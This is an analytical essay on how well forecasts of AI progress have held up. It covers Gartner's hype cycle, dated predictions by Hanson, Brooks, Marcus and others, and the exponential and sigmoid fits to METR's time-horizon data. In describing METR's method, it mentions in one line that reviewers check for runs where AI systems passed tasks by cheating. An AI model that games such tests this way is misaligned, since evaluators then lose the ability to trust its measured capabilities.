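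Whether the forecast for machine learning and its main modern form, deep learning, was late or early depends on whose adoption is counted. By 2022 anyone who used a smartphone's voice assistant, a translation app or a web search engine was using deep learning. Adoption among consumers had therefore easily passed 30 percent, probably before the forecast window opened, so the forecast was late for them. It was early for firms that build and run their own models, because adoption among them had not clearly reached 30 percent. Gartner's clients are mostly organisations, which suggests counting these firms rather than consumers, but many of those clients also used deep learning inside software they had bought.

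Generative AI has the most complete record. BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) says generative AI first appeared on Gartner's emerging technologies chart in 2020. It reached the peak in 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and in 2024 Gartner said it had passed the peak. A Gartner analyst later said it was starting to enter the trough and that some technologies never come out.

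By the general rule of three to five years, generative AI should have completed the cycle between 2023 and 2025, but Gartner still placed it in the trough in 2025. Gartner's 2023 forecast allows until 2028, so it could still prove correct. Gartner (2026) reported in October that concerns about generative AI had shifted from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and pay for themselves. This fits Gartner's description of the trough, in which early adopters complain of poor performance and low returns.

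Linden and Fenn's signs would have given a forecaster little help in choosing a band for generative AI. It had signs of a fast technology, since it was easy to use, ran on existing devices, and moved quickly from consumers to companies. But it also had signs of a slow one, since it inspired a science-fiction-style fascination and depended on scarce skills. In 2003 Linden and Fenn had put AI as a whole in the slow group.

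### Looking for the trough in generative AI

If generative AI entered the trough, the decline should be visible outside Gartner's charts. Linden and Fenn describe the trough as a period of falling media interest, negative press, failed trials and a wave of vendor closures and mergers. In *Unveiling the Generative AI boom*, Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez (2026) looked for similar signs. They chose indicators that anyone could check, covering venture capital investment, new company formation, website traffic, Google searches and news coverage around the world.

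Mora-López and colleagues found growth on most of these measures. According to *Has the AI hype peaked?*, a summary from Esade, the business school where one of the three researchers works, venture investment in generative AI kept rising while venture funding overall slowed. Media attention fluctuated but didn't collapse. Web traffic dipped between May and September 2023, and the researchers suspect that university holidays in the United States, China and Europe caused the dip. Traffic recovered as companies released better models. The researchers suggest that generative AI may skip some phases of the curve because companies offered it free to individuals, not just to corporate buyers.

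The study shows that generative AI did not suffer a general loss of interest or money. It is weaker evidence about disappointment inside companies, the main thing Gartner's current definition of the trough describes. None of the five indicators measures whether, for example, a bank's chatbot project was worth the investment. Investors can also keep funding a technology that disappoints its users, at least for a while. Mora-López and colleagues call their work exploratory, and they didn't decide in advance how large a fall would count as a trough.

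Gartner's own statements are similarly mixed. Its June 2024 report on AI, as quoted in 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment* (2024), said that generative AI had passed the peak of the hype cycle, but also that AI investment had reached a new high with a focus on generative AI, which in most cases had yet to deliver the expected business value. The curve was fairly accurate as a forecast of disappointing pilot projects, but an investor using it to forecast funding would have expected a decline. Gartner's documents support both readings, since Linden and Fenn's account of the trough includes failed trials and the bursting of a "microbubble" in vendors' share prices.

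The placement also had little bearing on how fast the technology improved. While Gartner was moving generative AI down from the peak, companies were releasing more capable models every few months, as Esade notes, so "trough" did not mean that technical progress had stalled.

### Whether the defence leaves anything to predict

Gartner and its users reply to the audits that the curve shows expectations and is meant to help organisations decide when to adopt. It is meant to keep them from buying a technology just because everyone is talking about it, or giving up on it just because the press has turned hostile. Armour argues that the chart is a "healthy checkpoint" even for readers who disagree with where Gartner places a technology, because it prompts them to ask whether they have a business case or are just caught up in the excitement. Gartner also tells aggressive organisations that they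 may adopt early for a competitive advantage, and conservative ones to wait unless the benefit is very large.

This is reasonable advice, and neither Mullany's nor the Economist's findings contradict it. But Gartner goes further, saying on its methodology page that the hype cycle gives "a view of how a technology or application will evolve over time". A 2009 review, *A model for picking technology winners?*, describes a book by the curve's inventor, Jackie Fenn, and her colleague Mark Raskino as claiming to offer managers a proven way to anticipate innovation in their industry. The audits bear on those claims, and the time bands only make sense as forecasts.

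Without the bands, Gartner's curve would still imply that very high expectations tend to fall, which is plausible but hard to use. A peak is by definition followed by a fall, so the prediction is informative only if an analyst can identify the peak before the fall begins. The curve also implies a recovery, which the Economist estimates happens in only four cases out of ten.

The timing advice also implies that organisations do better by buying at some phases than at others. A researcher could test this by comparing the returns of firms that adopted technologies at the peak, in the trough and on the slope, including technologies that failed. The audits described here don't test it because they follow technologies, not buyers. The comparison would also need a baseline rule that a manager can follow without a chart, such as waiting until a few competitors have reported good results.

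Linden and Fenn called the hype cycle a useful educational tool, but said that companies deciding which technologies to prioritize would do better with methods that rate opportunities against each other, such as scorecards. On that view, a company's planners can use the chart to explain to an executive why they are less excited than the press, but would base decisions about what to buy, and when, on other evidence.

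Gartner does publish testable predictions that don't depend on the curve. In October 2026 it reported that 17 percent of organisations had deployed AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and that more than 60 percent expected to do so within two years. It also expects organisations to cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. A survey could check that forecast after the deadline.

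## Case reports: dated predictions that deep learning would stall or mature slowly

Several prominent researchers have argued that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies nearly all current AI, would stall or take decades to mature. Like stage models, their arguments relied on earlier booms, the usual length of each phase, or a limit they thought was close. Some researchers gave a date or number that can be checked against what happened.

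These cases can show which steps of an argument held up and which didn't, but not how often such reasoning fails, because they aren't a random sample of forecasts. People tend to remember forecasts that had famous authors or turned out spectacularly right or wrong.

### Researchers' sense of their own progress

Robin Hanson, an economist who once worked as an AI researcher, built a forecast from how far AI had already come. Hanson (2012), in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that his specialty, reasoning with probabilities, had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without speeding up. A few veterans of the field roughly agreed. If researchers cover a share f of the distance in twenty years and keep to that pace, the number of years left is

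$$\frac{20}{f} - 20$$

That gives 180 years for 10 percent and 380 for 5 percent. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

Over the next five years he put the question to other experts. He asked them to judge their field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could redefine it around whatever had gone well. Some of their answers, with the dates the formula implies, were:

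| Field | Expert and year | Distance covered in 20 years | Implied date of human-level ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 2196 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Less than 1% | After 3994 |

The language estimates have fared worst. By 2023 chatbots could translate, summarise, answer questions and converse well enough to meet most of the goals of 1990s language research. If that counts as human level, it took about 10 years rather than the 80 projected from Cardie's estimate, and about 7 rather than the 180 projected from Kautz's, so the formula overestimated the time by factors of roughly 8 and 25. Kautz had noticed a marked acceleration in the previous five years, but the formula did not account for acceleration. Dollar's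 estimate looks much better. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks still described progress on jointed robot hands as very slow.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applies the formula to all of Hanson's answers and gets a median of 372 years from 2020. The same calculation on a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers gives 36 years. Hanson suggested that experience explained the gap, since he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. In the survey, answers from respondents with under ten years in their field implied 24 years, while answers from the eight with twenty years or more implied 142.

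But that pattern casts doubt on the steady pace the formula assumes. If progress had been steady, veterans would have seen more of it than newcomers, but both would have arrived at the same date. Either the newcomers exaggerated the progress or most of it was recent.

The formula also assumes that the inputs to research keep growing at the same rate. Researchers' computing power grew perhaps a thousandfold in the twenty years Hanson asked about, and another 372 years at that pace would multiply it by about 10⁵⁶. But companies sped up that growth. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) estimate in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that the computing power used by leading systems grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019. Those seven years brought as much growth as about 47 years at the old rate.

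It is too early to judge Hanson's overall forecast. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when the text generator GPT-3 was in the news, he gave 2150 as his median date and was "pretty sure" this would not happen within thirty years. He recalled leaving graduate school in 1983 to work on AI because new demonstrations had convinced him that machines were close to human ability, and said that similar demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950. In *AI Risk Again* (2023), written after ChatGPT's release, he added that people had panicked about automation roughly every three decades since the 1930s and had been wrong each time.

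### A bust that was due soon

Hanson also made a nearer-term forecast in *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, a 2016 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He compared deep learning to a new kind of pipe that is worth using only at the largest sizes. Such a pipe allows striking demonstrations, but most of the value of pipes lies in the many small ones. He argued that deep learning needed a lot of data and skilled staff, and that most firms that wanted it would do better with simple statistics on clean data. He concluded that it could not remake the world economy in two decades, and that a boom built on that hope "must soon bust".

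Ten years later the bust has not come. The closest it came was in 2022, when private investment in AI fell by about a quarter, according to Stanford University's AI Index, before ChatGPT revived it. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson had told AI Impacts that the boom looked no different from earlier ones. In January 2024, Brooks warned that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner", according to *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Hiltzik, 2024). Two years later, he called the current hype the craziest he had seen in fifty years.

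Hanson wrote that if deep learning were about to transform the economy, share prices in the area should have been rising far more than they were. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, was worth less than 60 billion dollars at the end of 2016 and more than 4 trillion in 2025. Share prices measure investors' expectations, which a crash could still prove wrong, but by Hanson's own test Nvidia's rise is evidence against his prediction.

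The pipe argument failed because its premise about cost stopped being true. In 2016, a firm that wanted deep learning usually had to train a network on its own data. With large language models, a few developers bear most of that expense. Each trains a model and sells access to it, so a small firm can use it for a small job without data scientists.

Hanson's claim about the economy has held up better. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Hanson replied that even if self-driving cars displaced most drivers, ten more occupations of that size would have to be displaced in the same period before the pace was clearly unusual. Nothing close to that has happened, though his two-decade forecast runs until 2036.

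### Brooks's scorecards

The sceptic Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and co-founder of the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, published *My Dated Predictions* on 1 January 2018 (Brooks, 2018). It starts from the observation that people underestimate how long adoption takes after a proof-of-concept demonstration. Brooks predicted dates for several dozen events in self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to score his predictions every January until 2050.

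Brooks later put typical durations on the stages in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026). He estimates that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and that well-engineered software takes twenty years or more to reach mass adoption. He expects hardware to take longer, and reshaping the economy to take over fifty years of large-scale use. He allows for a "gold rush" after the laboratory stage, when major improvements arrive about every six months, so his model doesn't imply slow gains in performance.

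The table shows some of the 2018 predictions that bear on AI, with results up to mid-2026.

| Event | Brooks's date | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular press runs stories that the deep learning era is over | By 2020 | Such stories appeared | None |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, 2023 | None, if they count |
| Conversational agent with long-term context, in wide use | 2025 | Brooks says it has not happened | At least a year too early |
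| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in part of a major US city | 2032 or later | Waymo in San Francisco in 2024, with remote helpers | About 8 years too late, if remote help is allowed |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 or later | Waymo in 5 cities in 2025, aiming for 10 in 2026 | None so far |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that carries a parcel from van to front hall | 2025 or later | No plausible demonstration | None so far |
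| Robot that helps the elderly with several physical tasks | 2028 or later | No dependable demonstration of even one task | None so far |

The predictions about robots have held up best. When Brooks has changed his mind, he has mostly decided that he was too optimistic. In 2026 he doubted that anyone would deploy a parcel-carrying robot this decade. His cautious forecasts were also more accurate than the industry's. He had collected 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives made around 2017, and by his count none of the 18 that have come due has come true.

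Brooks's date for the "next big thing" is harder to credit. He calls the year lucky and admits that he had no idea it would be language models. Only a year before settling on them, he had thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. He had also predicted something *beyond* deep learning, and language models are deep networks with many more layers, as he explains in the 2026 scorecard, so a stricter judge would not count them as its successor. His prediction about the press has a similar weakness. MIT Technology Review did report in January 2019 that the era of deep learning might be ending, as he had predicted, but such headlines were wrong about the technology.

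The accuracy of Brooks's taxi forecasts depends on whether cars that get remote help count as driverless. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's service "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted would arrive eight years later than it did, but he didn't count it, because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck. His strict definition was reasonable, since developers in 2018 were promising cars that needed no such help. Yet Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, agreed to count Waymo-style services when scoring his 50-city prediction, which he expects to prove correct anyway. If the looser rule applied to both predictions, he would be right about how fast the taxis spread but about eight years too pessimistic about when a city would first have them.

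Brooks may have judged his prediction about conversational agents too harshly. ChatGPT was fluent enough by 2023, but he marked the prediction as missed because ChatGPT lacked lasting memory. OpenAI began adding a memory of past conversations in 2024. Brooks wants more than stored notes, including something like human episodic memory, but a more lenient judge could call the 2025 date correct.

Most of Brooks's dates are given as "no earlier than", which, like Gartner's "more than ten years", can be wrong only if the event happens sooner. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2050" beside every entry would have had a nearly perfect record, but the predictions would have been uninformative. Of the 14 entries on robotics and AI, only about six include a date by which something should have happened, and three of those concern what academics and journalists would say. In July 2026 Brooks also scored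 seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 before their outcomes were known, though his reasons were sound. For example, Waymo would have to expand from about ten cities to fifty in a single year.

When a reader asked whether cycles were getting shorter, especially with generative AI, Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake and that everyone in his examples had made it too. But technologies do seem to reach new countries faster than they used to, although development time hasn't clearly fallen. Consumers also took up ChatGPT in far less than Brooks's twenty years. His figure fits better for firms that have to rebuild their operations around new software, which is the case he describes.

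### Readiness levels and general systems

Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Emilia Gómez and José Hernández-Orallo applied technology readiness levels to AI in *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* (2021). They gave each technology a grade for each degree of generality, so a translation program for a single topic would be graded separately from one for any text. Narrow versions had reached high levels, while general versions were still at low ones. The researchers then used the history of these grades to suggest near-term and medium-term trends.

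That was a fair description of AI in 2021, and it still fits self-driving cars, which work without a driver in some cities but not everywhere. Language technology developed in the opposite order. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a general system in November 2022, and other companies then adapted such models to narrower jobs. A forecaster who expected language technology to master one task after another before becoming general would have been wrong about the order as well as the date.

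The size of that error in years depends on which earlier technology the forecaster used as a guide and on how strictly one grades ChatGPT. Hundreds of millions of people use it, but it still invents facts, so it arguably qualifies for level 9 in conversation but not in legal research.

### The projected price of a lower error rate

Thompson and colleagues gave the most quantitative argument that deep learning would run into a limit. They used 1,058 papers to examine how much more computation each improvement in accuracy had taken. For ImageNet, a test in which systems sort photographs into a thousand categories, they fitted a straight line to error rate against computation, with both on logarithmic scales. The slope was −0.11, so computation rises with roughly the ninth power of performance, defined as one divided by the error rate. The 95 percent range for that power was 7 to about 14.

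A projection then needs only one formula:

$$\text{new cost} = \text{old cost} \times \left(\frac{\text{old error}}{\text{new error}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

In 2020 the best error rate was 11.5 percent, and training a system that good cost about 1 million dollars. Thompson and colleagues took 5 percent as their next target, and in *IEEE Spectrum* a year later they noted that the trend in error rates pointed to about 2025. Going from 11.5 to 5 improves performance 2.3 times, so the cost depends almost entirely on α:

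| Basis for the projection | Extra computation | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| α = 4, the theoretical minimum | 28 times | 28 million |
| α = 7, the low end of the estimated range | 340 times | 340 million |
| α = 9, the central estimate | 1,800 times | 1.8 billion |
| α = 14, a separate estimate from hardware used | 116,000 times | About 100 billion |
| An exponential curve instead of a power law | 10 trillion times | 10 million trillion |

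The published projection was $100 billion, which matches the hardware estimate. Thompson and colleagues also published an exponential version because it fitted the data about as well as the power law. The two projections differ by a factor of 100 million at a target not far beyond the data. S-curves have the same identification problem, since curves that fit the available data about equally well can give very different forecasts.

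Later systems needed much less computation than the published trend predicted. In 2022 Google's CoCa model cut the ImageNet error to 9.0 percent after about five days of training on 2,048 specialised chips. Based on the chips' peak speeds, that was about four times the computation used for NoisyStudent, the leading system when Thompson and colleagues wrote. The increase would have been 31 times with an α of 14 and 9 times with an α of 9. A fourfold increase corresponds to an α between 5 and 6. Two systems aren't enough to determine α, and CoCa learned from far more images, so the comparison mainly shows how quickly a change of method can shift the trend.

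The 5 percent target may be impossible to score. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) that at least 6 percent of ImageNet's test labels are wrong, so a system with an error rate under 5 percent would have to reproduce some of the mistakes.

The projection for object detection, in which a system must draw boxes around the objects in a picture, was off by much more. Thompson and colleagues started from an error of 46.7 percent, again at about $1 million, and estimated an exponent of around 50. On their curve, reaching 34 percent error would cost more than $1 trillion. Co-DETR reached 34 percent in 2023 with a network of roughly 300 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), fewer than NoisyStudent's 480 million. Even if Co-DETR cost a few million dollars to train, the projection was too high by a factor of several hundred thousand.

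Part of the reason is that the exponent is one divided by the fitted slope, so a small error in a shallow slope becomes a large error in the exponent. Thompson and colleagues acknowledged that hardware use is only a rough measure of computation, and this kind of noise flattens the fitted line. If noise flattens a slope of 0.04 to 0.02, the exponent rises from 25 to 50, and the formula then raises the performance ratio to that power.

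Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay these bills. They argued that if current trends continued, deep learning could not reach the targets, so researchers would have to find more efficient methods or let performance stagnate. They estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, on a fixed budget, the hundred-thousandfold gain needed for 5 percent would take about fifteen years, until around 2035.

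Researchers did find more efficient methods, but the cost of the leading systems also rose steeply. By 2026, Brooks estimated that training a new language model cost billions of dollars, at least a thousand times as much as training the best image classifier of 2020. Thompson and colleagues were right that progress would depend on enormous increases in computation, but they underestimated how much companies would be willing to spend.

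### When spending on computation had to slow

In *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that the computation used to train the largest models could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, as it had from 2012 to 2018. They expected cost, chip supply and the difficulty of running so many chips together to end that pace soon, and argued that AI could not rely on more computation alone for another decade.

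Lohn and Musser were right that the trend would break within the few years they predicted. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost roughly 5 million dollars. If training costs had kept doubling every 3.4 months, they would have matched the size of the American economy, then a little over 20 trillion dollars a year, after about 22 doublings, in late 2026. Actual training costs are in the billions, thousands of times lower.

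Lohn and Musser recommended more work on efficient algorithms but did not forecast stagnation. Such a forecast would have been wrong. Developers pursued efficient algorithms alongside larger training runs, and training computation kept growing several-fold a year. Even at fourfold a year, it rises a thousandfold in five years.

### Marcus and the wall

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of deep learning, listed ten limits of the method in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (January 2018), including its need for huge amounts of data, weak transfer to unfamiliar situations and answers that users can't fully trust. He warned that overblown expectations could bring on another AI winter. In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (*Nautilus*, March 2022), he pointed out that scaling laws, the regular curves along which larger networks had been improving, were observations,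 like Moore's law, that might stop holding. He also argued that size was improving models' fluency much more than their truthfulness.

Neither piece gave a date, but "hitting" implied that the wall was close. ChatGPT came out eight months after the second piece and GPT-4 a year after it, and models have kept improving since. The claim was wrong as a forecast of performance, but the complaint about truthfulness has held up much better. In January 2026 Brooks was still describing lawyers and judges whose AI-written documents cited cases that did not exist.

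Marcus has replied that the later gains support him. He had long argued that neural networks needed to work with symbolic methods, and developers connected language models to symbolic tools, such as code interpreters, that follow explicit rules. This is a fair point about how the systems work, but his 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall was still wrong about pace. A reader at the time would reasonably have expected progress to slow until the field changed course, but progress did not slow.

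Marcus's more specific forecasts have a better record. In December 2022 he published a list of predictions for GPT-4, then unreleased, including that it would still make up facts and reason unreliably. Both proved correct three months later. He also predicted that developers would not be able to connect its output reliably to other software. That prediction was soon outdated, because OpenAI added a feature for this purpose in June 2023 and companies later used it to build agents. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. He scored them himself, and a forecast such as no artificial general intelligence next year comes true if nothing changes for twelve months. Forecasts of no change also did well over short periods for lamps and printers.

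In May 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not manage three of five tasks by 2029. The tasks were to follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk did not take the bet. AI has advanced much faster on the code and the proofs than on the cooking, and whether the forecast holds may depend on how strictly a judge reads "bug-free" and "arbitrary".

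## Curve fits to AI performance data

To fit a curve to AI progress, a forecaster needs a measure of performance that stays comparable over many years. Most benchmarks are unsuitable because their scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so they level off even if AI systems keep improving. In March 2025, METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced a measure with no fixed maximum, the time horizon. Researchers have since fitted both exponential curves and S-curves to METR's data, and newer AI models have exceeded both kinds of forecast.

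### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. It measures how difficult a task the system can handle, not how long the system can run. AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

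1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark as passed or failed.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task.
3. It gives the AI system the same instructions plus a set of tools, and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the system passed by cheating.
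4. It fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
5. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.
6. It repeats this for many systems and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human completion time for 29 percent of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

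The curve in step 4 is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the system's horizon and β sets how sharply success falls with length. When t equals h, p is one half. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, not in calendar time, so using it doesn't assume that progress will level off.

OpenAI's GPT-5 illustrates the formula. A LessWrong post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, puts its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 percent success and 25 minutes for 80 percent. Those horizons imply a β of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 an 89 percent chance of success on a ten-minute task and a 26 percent chance on an eight-hour one. These are averages over very uneven results. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

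### The seven-month doubling

METR published the first results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that February, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Across the leading systems since GPT-2 in 2019, the horizon had doubled about every seven months, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the horizon explained 98 percent of the variation. METR extrapolated the line and predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

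METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves, but the exponential fitted much better. It rejected the logistic curve because it saw no sign of growth slowing, which would have made any fitted ceiling as unreliable as those from early fits to simulated S-curves. METR's logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future.

### A sigmoid fitted to the same data

In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania published *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which fitted a sigmoid, or logistic S-curve, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The fitted curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published.

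They compared this curve with METR's exponential and with three versions of a more complex model. The table gives the mean squared error of each and its square root, which is roughly the typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning ability, both sigmoids | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
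| Base and reasoning ability, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning ability, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

The sigmoid's lead is weaker evidence than it looks. Ge and the Bastanis fitted it by minimising errors in minutes, the same measure they used for the comparison, whereas METR fitted its exponential by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon. The total error in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models, because missing a two-hour horizon by 5 percent adds more error than missing a two-minute horizon by 100 percent. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential, and neither curve was tested on held-out data. Ge and the Bastanis acknowledge all of this and call the comparison unfair.

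Fitting the horizon in minutes also helps explain the early inflection date. From late 2024 to late 2025 the horizon grew by a fairly steady number of minutes a month, as it would in the middle of an S-curve, but a handful of noisy points on an exponential can look the same. METR and the Pennsylvania group fitted the same kind of curve to overlapping data and got inflection points years apart, which is a good reason not to trust either date.

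### Stacked S-curves

Ge and the Bastanis also had a theory of why growth might look exponential and then stop. They argued that two technologies had driven progress in turn. Developers first improved the base model by adding data and computing power. When those gains slowed, developers began training models to reason, meaning to work through a problem in steps before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. In simplified form, the model is

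$$h = \gamma_1 \, B(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2 R(d)\bigr)$$

where d is a model's release date, B is base ability, R is reasoning ability (zero for models without it), and γ₁ and γ₂ scale the two parts. When B and R are both sigmoids, the best fit puts the inflection point of base ability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

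A theorem supports the general idea. It takes k technologies, each an S-curve, and multiplies them together:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - i\alpha)}}$$

Here x is time, and the inflection points come at regular intervals of α, which must be at least 2. By the theorem, f grows exponentially until the first inflection point, grows at a declining exponential rate between the first and the last, and levels off after the last. Someone watching only the total could therefore see many years of rapid growth with no sign of a ceiling, even though every component has one.

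The growth rate makes the pattern easier to see. Differentiating the logarithm of f gives

$$\frac{d \ln f}{dx} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - i\alpha)}}\right)$$

Each term is close to 1 before that technology's inflection point and close to 0 after it, so the growth rate is roughly the number of technologies that have not yet levelled off. With three technologies, the rate starts near 3 and drops to about 2, then 1, then 0.

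This shows that a long exponential record doesn't rule out a plateau. In the theorem, growth slows in steps well before it stops, so forecasters can watch for those steps. A stack can speed up only if a new technology joins it, as reasoning does in the fitted model. The data don't show whether reasoning was the last technology to join.

Ge and the Bastanis leave experts in the field to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will follow. They say they have not validated their assumption that the two abilities multiply, and that splitting progress into only two parts leaves out other important factors. They offer a plausible alternative to METR's trend, not a refutation, and consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

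### The implied ceiling and the models that passed it

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so doubling the horizon on the single sigmoid's inflection date, 6 June 2025, gives an estimate of its ceiling. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, had a horizon of 92 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released on 9 July, had one of 110 minutes. Interpolating linearly between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. Using o3's horizon instead would give 3.1 hours, and using Grok 4's would give 3.7 hours.

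| Model (all by Anthropic) | Date METR added it | Estimated horizon | Interval | Multiple of the 3.4-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | About 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8 May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 | At least 4.7 |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data. METR published its estimate for that model seven weeks before the sigmoid paper appeared, though the sigmoid's ceiling was still within the estimate's interval. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, even the low end of the interval is well above the ceiling. The sigmoid's forecast failed within three months of its last data point.

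Ge and the Bastanis used METR's original suite of 170 tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026, METR switched to a suite of 228 tasks, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The sigmoid's ceiling and the later estimates are therefore based on slightly different measures.

The mismatch probably doesn't explain the sigmoid's failure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing by 2.3 still leaves the Opus 4.6 estimate at 5.2 hours and reduces 16 hours to 7.

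METR's seven-month doubling trend did no better over this period. Starting from 50 minutes in February 2025, it gives about 2.6 hours in February 2026 and a little over 3 hours that spring. The measured horizons were four to five times as high. By then the trend had risen only to about the sigmoid's ceiling, so the two forecasts were wrong by similar amounts, even though the sigmoid used about eight more months of data. When Nagy and colleagues extended technology cost trends, their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years, so the horizon has been much less predictable than technology costs.

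Extrapolating the old trend from a newer model still underestimated progress. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculated that starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours, growth at the historical rate would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview was already near that level in the spring.

The stacked model's forecast was also wrong. It nearly matches the seven-month trend until July 2026, when the trend reaches a horizon of four or five hours, but Mythos Preview was already far above that by May. The model also predicted that growth would begin to level off in the second half of the year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, instead estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which multiplies the horizon tenfold in a year.

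Both approaches underestimated progress. The trend's growth rate was too low, which refitting to newer data could correct, whereas the sigmoid predicted that horizons would never exceed a few hours.

### Whether progress sped up

The doubling time has fallen with nearly every new estimate. Ryan Greenblatt calculated it separately for 2024 and 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

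| Estimate | Period covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | About 6 months (185 days) |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | January to August 2025 | About 4.5 months (135 days) |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Recent models | About 3.6 months |

A logistic curve's percentage growth rate can only fall as the technology improves. If the horizon's growth rate has risen, no single logistic curve can describe the whole series since 2019, whatever its ceiling, though a stack of S-curves still could.

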